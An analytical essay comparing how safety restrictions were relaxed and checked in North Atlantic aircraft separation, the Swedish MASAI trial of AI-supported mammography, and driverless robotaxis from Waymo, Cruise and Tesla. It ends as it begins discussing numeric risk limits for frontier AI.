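In the North Atlantic, the estimated vertical risk has been above the overall target every year since 2022. The table combines estimates and flight hours from ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024, 2025). The last column shows the average time between collisions that each rate implies at that year's traffic.

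| Year | Flight hours | Vertical risk (target 5 × 10⁻⁹) | Average years between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.15 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 |
| 2022 | 1.90 million | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 119 |
| 2023 | 2.11 million | 20.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 47 |
| 2024 | 2.25 million | 33.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 27 |
| 2025 | 2.39 million | 22.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 38 |

At 2025 traffic levels, the target would allow one collision every 167 years. ICAO's figure is about 83 years because it is the average time per fatal accident, and each collision counts as two.

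Time spent at wrong levels accounted for 90% of the vertical risk in 2024. The number of deviations that contributed to the estimate rose only from 44 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the estimated risk rose by more than 60%. A few long events had a large effect, including one that lasted 71 minutes. Even without the four longest, the estimate would have been 17.3 × 10⁻⁹, over three times the target. In 2025, two long events accounted for 44% of the risk, and without them it would still have been 12.4 × 10⁻⁹.

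The most common cause of risky events in 2025 was missed, late or incomplete coordination between air traffic control units. If one unit changes an aircraft's level and does not tell the next, the second unit may assign that level to another aircraft. Crews also failed to act on text messages from controllers, or incorrectly carried out the procedure for avoiding bad weather. Interference with satellite navigation added to the coordination work.

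An incident in November 2024 shows how little protection can remain. An aircraft climbed without clearance and levelled off beside another flying in the same direction at the same height. The other crew happened to be using the permitted sideways offset, 2 nm to the right of its track. Offsets work best when crews choose at random between the centreline, 1 nm and 2 nm. In 2025 one operator flew on the centreline 70% of the time, and another chose 1 nm 99.9% of the time. If everyone always chose 1 nm, aircraft flying in the same direction would be just as likely to meet as if they all stayed on the centreline.

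Other regions have also missed the target. For 2024 the Pacific's monitoring agency, PARMO, recorded 90 large height deviations totaling 880.5 minutes at wrong levels, and the risk in Pacific airspace exceeded the target. North East Asia met it despite 123 reported deviations. In airspace that NAARMO assessed for 2023, the risk exceeded the target even though the 63 deviations lasted only 48 minutes in total. A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of risk unless analysts also know how long each one lasted and how much traffic was nearby.

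### Continuing above the target

ICAO tells a region that exceeds the risk target to find out why and act to bring the risk back down, but it does not tell the region to restore 2,000-foot separation. Its rules do provide for wider separation in particular situations. Controllers must give more space to an aircraft that can no longer hold its height accurately, and they should consider temporarily suspending the 1,000-foot minimum where they expect prolonged severe turbulence.

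There is a good reason not to return to 2,000 feet just because the overall target is missed. ICAO does not consider how often people make errors to depend on the separation minimum, and a controller could forget to coordinate a level change under either rule. Wider spacing would also leave seven levels instead of thirteen between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Each level would hold more traffic, so an aircraft that joined the wrong one would be more likely to encounter another aircraft. Wider spacing would help with some mistakes, such as stopping a climb 1,000 feet too early or too late, but it might make others more dangerous.

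The case for the smaller minimum therefore depends on meeting the technical target. If altimeters became much less accurate, halving the number of levels would be a direct remedy. Authorities use the overall target to judge whether people and procedures are safe enough at the current spacing. When they are not, the remedies are mostly training, better messages and better coordination. This is a reason to keep the smaller minimum when risk exceeds the overall target, but it does not make the excess risk acceptable.

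The North Atlantic authorities have been more reassuring. ICAO's report for 2025 maintains that the airspace meets or exceeds global safety expectations even if it misses the target "in an individual calendar year". At a workshop in April 2026, ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) described the system as "operationally sound today". Both documents note that there were no accidents.

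These reassurances are weak. The vertical risk exceeded the target in four consecutive years, so one bad year can't explain it. The absence of accidents is also almost no evidence of safety, because four years without a vertical collision were likely either way. The chance was 91% if the published estimates for 2022 to 2025 are right, and would have been 98% if the risk had been exactly at the target.

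ICAO's argument about changes in reporting is stronger. Reported events of all kinds rose by 38% in 2025, which ICAO attributes mainly to a new procedure under which crews no longer receive a separate clearance for the ocean crossing. Controllers now also have satellite surveillance, which helps them detect deviations and end them sooner. If earlier reports missed many events, the real risk may have risen less than the estimated risk, but it was also higher in the earlier years than the published figures.

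The authorities have responded with guidance for crews, safety bulletins and work with airlines and control units. They are also changing the collision risk model, starting with the results for 2026. The new model will describe nearby traffic more accurately and reduce the influence of unusually long events. This may be justified, because the old model does not fully reflect what controllers can now see and correct. But a long event can still be dangerous, and giving it less weight will lower the risk estimate without making any flight safer.

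The 1980 dispute raised the same difficulty, but the planning group had calibrated its sideways target with the original model. The vertical target came from accident records, so it is fair to keep that target when switching to a more accurate model, provided the new model is more accurate and not just less cautious. Applying the new model to the data for 2021 to 2025 would show how much of any later fall in estimated risk comes from the change of method.

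## Removing the second reader in breast cancer screening

Swedish researchers could test a looser screening rule directly, in a randomised trial with a limit on harm set in advance, because cancers that screening misses are common enough to count. Aircraft collisions are so rare that aviation authorities had to use a model to estimate how often they happen.

Double reading, the restriction tested here, requires two radiologists to examine every mammogram. Gommers (2026) writes in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* that this is normal practice in most European countries and that European guidelines recommend it. Nearly all the mammograms are of healthy breasts. In the Netherlands, screening found cancer in 0.72% of participants in 2024. Even with two readers, about one in four cancers among Dutch participants is found only after a clear screening result.

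The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

### How the score set the number of readers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 105,934 women took part at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The invitation letters explained the trial, and 172 women opted out. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer assigned her at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

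In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara (version 1.7.0) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists were told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk scores for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. About a tenth of examinations should have scored 10 on this scale, but only 7.2% did. The software failed for 342 women, and the clinics went back to standard reading for them.

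Radiologists in the AI group could see the score as they read, and at the end of each reading they switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers wanted the scores to lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones. MASAI therefore tested several changes together, and it can't show how much of the result came from the marks and scores and how much from having fewer readers.

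Combining these functions is dangerous because a low score for a cancer both removes the second radiologist and makes the first less suspicious. A shared power supply creates the same weakness in an automatic landing system. A calculation that treated the software and the radiologist as independent checks would not account for this weakness. The trial did not need to assume independence because it counted the cancers that the whole arrangement missed.

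### The 20% margin

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and patients are less likely to survive them.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (Walker, White and colleagues, 2025) explains that such trials are useful when a new method has some other advantage, such as lower cost, and researchers want to know whether its outcomes are importantly worse than those of current practice. The researchers have to define "importantly" beforehand by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that will still count as non-inferior.

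The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20%. It justifies this only by citing "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload", and does not explain how the researchers weighed one against the other. The data did not require this number, just as they did not require the British regulators' factor of ten for automatic landing.

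With double reading, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's margin allowed a 20% rise, which would be 0.35 per 1,000, or one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. AI support saved about 0.9 readings per woman, so the margin allowed up to one extra interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved.

The 20% margin could also allow a much larger percentage increase in missed cancers. Many interval cancers grow quickly after screening or are invisible on the mammogram, so no reader could have found them. Gommers reports that specialists reviewing the old images consider 14% to 35% of interval cancers to have been missed. If only missed cancers increased, a 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean 57% to 143% more missed cancers.

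### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues published the detection and workload results first. The interval cancer results took longer because every participant needed two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported them in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

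| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer of the AI group's interval cancers were large (38 against 48) and fewer were of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but these numbers are also small.

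### Comparing the confidence interval with the margin

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. It did show, at that level of confidence, that AI support does not increase them by more than the 20% margin, because the whole interval lies below 1.20.

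The lack of a significant difference does not establish non-inferiority, because a tiny trial will almost never find one, however bad the new method is. The table compares MASAI's result with two invented ones.

| Trial | Ratio (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | No | Yes |
| Same ratio, a quarter of the women | 0.88 (0.49–1.59) | No | No |
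| Very large trial, slightly worse method | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) | Yes, worse | Yes |

In the third case the new method is definitely worse, but by less than the researchers had agreed to tolerate. The result still counts as "non-inferior", which readers could mistake for "just as good".

MASAI passed narrowly. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, and with 93 in the double-reading group, the usual formula allows at most 83. If the two methods were equally good, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of passing, because the AI group needed roughly 11% fewer interval cancers to bring the top of the confidence interval below 1.20. A trial would need about 540,000 women to give an equally good method an 80% chance of passing.

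The trial had about a 2.5% chance of approving a method that raised interval cancers by exactly 20%, but about a 75% chance of failing a method that was just as good as double reading. The planners of the 60 nm spacing had limited both error rates to 5%. The narrow pass still counts even though the trial would often fail good methods, and the higher detection rate makes it more believable. But a 15% rise in interval cancers is still possible on this evidence.

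### Why a trial could settle the question

The most important condition was that the harm is frequent. The two groups together had 175 interval cancers, enough for a rough comparison. A similar trial of aircraft spacing over the ocean would almost certainly have ended with no collisions in either group, and that would have shown very little, as the earlier zero-failure calculations show.

The harm is also easy to identify and limited in scale. Pathology reports and the regional cancer registry showed which women had cancer, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the software. A missed cancer can be fatal, but it harms only one patient, so the trial could loosen the rule for half of the women without endangering the rest.

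Random assignment created a control group to serve as the baseline. The two groups were almost the same age and attended the same clinics. The same sixteen radiologists read both groups' images, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If the clinics had introduced the software and compared the results with earlier years, better machines or an older population could have explained the difference. A control group also removes the need for an absolute target, because people only have to decide how many more interval cancers than in that group are acceptable.

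Reading a mammogram was also the same task in December 2022 as in April 2021, and the researchers used one version of the program throughout.

An early check on detection rates reduced the danger to participants. These rates are available long before interval cancer rates, and a sharp fall would have been a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This interim result was good reason to continue the trial, but it could not replace the main outcome, since a program could find many slow-growing tumours and still miss the dangerous ones.

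### Where the evidence stops

MASAI covered one part of Sweden, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. In comments in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez added that the readers had moderate to high experience. Eleven of the sixteen read over 5,000 examinations a year. A reader's experience matters more when one person reads alone.

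Results from other countries are encouraging but come from weaker studies that did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women that found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

Software updates are a harder problem, because a hospital that buys the program today may not get the version the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so more than half would still have gone to a single reader under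 MASAI's rules. The update looks like an improvement, but a study of old images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

Running a new trial for every version of the AI system would be slow, and comparing each version only with the last one would let small increases in risk add up. Continuing to compare new versions with double reading would guard against this, but a programme that has abandoned double reading no longer has that control group.

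The other unresolved question is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Gommers puts the usual estimate at up to 10% of cancers found at screening. In MASAI, AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the other 65 were probably tumours that would have surfaced later or not at all. Early detection may save lives when a tumour would have surfaced later, but tumours that would never have surfaced expose women to needless treatment and inflate the new method's sensitivity, because each one counts as a correctly detected cancer.

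Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers matter. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that have not invaded nearby tissue) than the control group, but twelve more high-grade ones. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 67 in the control group and 100 in the AI group. The next screening rounds should help settle whether the extra cancers matter. If AI mainly finds harmful cancers earlier, later rounds should find fewer of them in the women who had AI-supported reading.

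### What screening programmes have done since

Sweden started to loosen the rule before the main result arrived. In June 2024 HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), a technology assessment for the region where MASAI took place, concluded that AI with a radiologist found at least as many cancers as double reading, but could draw no conclusion about interval cancers. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, was one of the assessment's experts. Three months later Region Skåne's statement of the same title (2024) recommended allowing an AI system and one radiologist to read screening mammograms, and asked clinics that adopted the method to monitor patient outcomes.

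The council thus accepted the detection rate as sufficient evidence 16 months before *The Lancet* published the trial's primary outcome. That result supported the decision, but the council could not have known that it would. The council's wording is also looser than MASAI's procedure, because it does not require a second radiologist for high-risk images. It is closer to another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that this arrangement found 4% more cancers than double reading and was non-inferior on detection.

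The software saves the time of radiologists, who are in short supply, but the council did not expect it to save money. A radiologist needs so little time per mammogram that the software cost more than the reading it replaced.

In a presentation on breast screening, Sjödin (2025) listed Skåne and at least five other Swedish regions that planned to introduce AI-supported mammography. By early 2026, according to Lund University, many regions had begun to do so.

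Other countries have been more cautious. Norway plans to check that the software reads mammograms no worse than radiologists do before starting a randomised trial, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Advantages and disadvantages of artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*. The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) that the Irish health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026.

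England began a much larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the trial, at 30 sites, tests whether software can replace the second reader. If a trial of that size used a 20% margin and two equal groups, and interval cancers were as frequent as in Sweden, it would pass a method as good as the current one about nine times in ten.

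## Removing the human safety driver from cars

Car crashes, like interval cancers, happen often enough to give a measurable rate. But nobody has run a randomised trial of driverless cars, so analysts compare a fleet's crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on the same roads.

The restriction here is the safety driver, who is trained to take over when the software makes a mistake. A robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) saves no labour while it still needs a safety driver. Unlike moving aircraft closer together, removing the safety driver could lower total risk, because a driverless car may crash less often than the human-driven car it replaces.

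### Who decides, and by what standard

No federal agency in the United States approves a driverless car before it enters service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes companies report crashes and can order recalls, but the states decide whether a car may operate without a safety driver. California splits that decision between two agencies. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where the company's robotaxis may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews its plan for passenger safety.

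Texas relies more on the companies. Electrek reports that Tesla certified its own cars as Level 4, meaning they can do all the driving within set conditions and stop safely without human help. Texas then authorised 42 of them, compared with 577 of Waymo's.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise automated vehicles. The Act requires safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

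None of these rules sets a maximum rate of crashes or deaths. American regulators mostly ask whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, and Waymo has made the absence of unreasonable risk the goal of its safety case. A regulator can apply this standard after a single alarming incident, but a company can't use it to work out in advance how safe its cars must be.

Researchers and companies usually test whether a self-driving car is safer than the average human driver, because they can measure the average crash rate. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver. The British standard is stricter because it compares the car with a careful driver, but nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo uses simulation to compare its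 software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), the same formula as for flight hours without a collision. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/n

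A record with no deaths therefore becomes convincing once the fleet has driven far enough that three deaths would be expected at the target rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives could not establish safety before release.

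The answer depends heavily on which human rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so excluding those crashes gives a rough rate for sober drivers. Some experts want robotaxis to be much safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

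| Rate to beat | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers, 2022 | 1.34 | 224 million |
| US drivers, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2013 rate without alcohol-related crashes | 0.64 | about 470 million |
| One tenth of the 2013 rate | 0.109 | 2.75 billion |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It adds about 50 million every three months, so it passed 275 million in early July and had probably reached about 350 million by the start of December.

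This does not settle the question, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist died in Arizona after running into the back of a Waymo. If these were the only fatal crashes, the multiplier in the formula rises from 3 to 6.3, and the upper limit on the rate through June 2026 is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Both this calculation and the human rate count fatal crashes regardless of who was at fault.

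Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving and 96 deaths. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week.

### Waymo's crash record

The answer is much clearer for less severe crashes. The table compares Waymo's crashes over its driverless miles through June 2026 with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

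| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo did not need a non-inferiority margin, since even the least favorable end of each interval is a large improvement. The result is less certain for single cities and some types of crash. By March 2026, Waymo had had no serious crashes in Atlanta. Average human drivers would have been expected to have 1.2, but they would also have had a 30% chance of having none. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag numbered 9, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be luck.

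The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would be expected to have 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. These include crashes in which a human driver hits a Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises it and reports consistent results from a comparison of crash types, which needs no mileage figures.

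Some evidence also comes from outside the company. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

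### Adjusting the human benchmark

A fair benchmark for driverless cars has to measure human crash rates on the kinds of roads those cars use. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because the benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The method does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

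Robotaxi companies also have to report even light bumps, while human drivers often report nothing. Excluding collisions with pedestrians and riders, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

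A third adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, much as aviation counts one collision as two accidents. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo hits another car, the company's total includes only the Waymo's miles, so its crash rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate of crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

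The exposure unit is open to dispute. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer on how well the cars drive, but passengers and cities may care more about harm per useful trip. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, and only miles with a passenger counted, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 64%. The human benchmark includes few empty miles, because a private car always carries at least its driver.

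Reimer objects that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Safety engineers raised the same problem in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One contributor agreed that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change, but thought the calculation was still useful because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

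Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. This problem has shrunk as the fleet has grown. At the current 4 million miles a week, cars running a new version would take about four weeks to cover the distance in which human drivers would be expected to have three serious crashes. If the cars had none, that would be good evidence that the new version is safer than human drivers. Detecting that a new version is worse than the previous one takes much longer, because Waymo has had only one serious crash per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at the current pace.

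### Evidence from before the driver leaves

All these crash statistics became available after companies had removed the safety drivers. Before removing them, a company has to rely on supervised driving, simulation and gradually expanding where its cars may go.

During supervised testing, the company records when the safety driver takes over, and California makes it report these interventions. Interventions, like track errors over the North Atlantic, are frequent and might reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. But unlike a track error, which is a physical distance, an intervention depends on a person's judgement. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company could halve the rate by changing its instructions to drivers, without making the software safer.

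There is also no agreed formula for converting interventions into an expected crash rate, whereas Reich's collision model did this kind of conversion for track errors. Developers instead use simulation to work out what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. The result depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

Simulation can also replay crashes that human drivers had. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are decent evidence that the cars avoid human mistakes, but replaying human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

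Minor crashes are another possible precursor, since they are far more common than deaths, but the ratio between the two may differ between human drivers and machines. In the human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% for Waymo. An analyst who assumed the human ratio would have expected about ten serious Waymo crashes instead of three. That assumption overstated the risk for Waymo, but it could understate the risk for a system that has few minor crashes but unusually severe ones.

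Staged expansion limits the damage if this evidence is misleading. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo starts on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. California also approves areas in steps. Until November 2025, Waymo could operate in the north of the state only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Each stage provides data for the next, but only about conditions the cars have already driven in.

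### Cruise in October 2023

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realised that someone might be under the car.

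The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially showing officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this account. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension restored the safety margin that the DMV had earlier allowed it to remove. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

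Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles. Average human drivers would have caused 0.05 deaths over that distance, so Cruise's record could show almost nothing about how often its cars would cause severe harm. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, and a collision count would not have exposed the danger until a car did it with someone trapped underneath. The case also shows how much oversight depends on the company's candour. California relied on Cruise for the video of the crash, whereas North Atlantic authorities measured aircraft track errors with their own radars.

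### Waymo's freeway restriction

California again restored a margin on 11 November 2026, this time before anyone was hurt. Waymo had begun offering passengers freeway trips in the state a year earlier. In spring 2026 its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction; Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

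Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another active construction zone, and at about the same time one tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV declared the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo paused freeway rides in other states too. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and still runs its service on ordinary streets.

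Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV therefore acted on a precursor to harm, as the North Atlantic planners did when they postponed the 60 nm spacing because of large track errors. Waymo's good record on city streets was little help, because its published comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

The DMV lacked a performance specification. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A limit on incursions per million freeway miles, like the North Atlantic limits on aircraft straying off course, would give Waymo a definite target. It would also have made it harder to resume service in July on the basis of an unproven software fix.

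### Tesla's removal of in-car monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. The cars had been in 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, which would be nearly four times the human rate. That comparison is unreliable because Tesla has to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't.

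Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July its head of AI software said that the fleet had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incident, and that in any reported incidents other road users had hit stationary Teslas (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal crash reports are a better guide, because Tesla decides for itself which crashes are notable and so can always report zero.

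*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, used those reports to count 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without, over nearly 2 million driverless miles through September. There were three driverless crashes a month between May and July, nine in August and six in September. One of these crashes sent someone to hospital.

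Tesla's crashes per mile appear to have fallen, although the newsletter presents the record as a decline in safety. If Tesla had driven about 400,000 driverless miles by the end of July, it had one crash per 44,000 miles up to then and one per 107,000 in the next two months. Crashes could still become more frequent because the fleet was growing so fast. Both mileage figures are rough, however, and there were too few crashes to establish a trend.

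They also provide little evidence about serious harm. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need to drive about 18 million driverless miles without a serious crash to show that it does better. It had driven about a ninth of that by September. Waymo's record can't substitute for the missing miles, because Tesla uses different software and sensors.

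It is also unclear how much of the safety margin provided by humans Tesla has removed. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving the car, usually after it had stopped or could not continue by itself. Three of these happened after Tesla began removing monitors. Waymo also has remote staff, but they send guidance to the software and do not steer. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. A remote driver may see less than a person in the car and depends on a radio link, so a safety case for Tesla's service would also have to include an estimate of the risk from remote driving.

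Tesla has kept expanding. In one week of October 2026 its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, although *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found that Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Tesla has also put its purpose-built Cybercab into service, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months. Tesla still can't sell driverless rides in California.

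## Proposals for numeric risk limits on frontier AI

Catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, unlike a car crash, is too rare for its risk to be measured by counting incidents. Anyone who sets a numeric limit on that risk therefore has to compare the limit with an estimate, as aviation authorities do for collisions. Several researchers want AI companies to set limits and check them this way. Companies and lawmakers have so far adopted the language of risk limits without setting numbers.

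### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

A company could apply a risk limit directly by estimating a model's risk before each release and adding safeguards until the estimate was within the limit. Most industries with risk limits apply them this way. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend an indirect use, in which the company uses the limit to decide which abilities should trigger which safeguards, then tests its models for those abilities.

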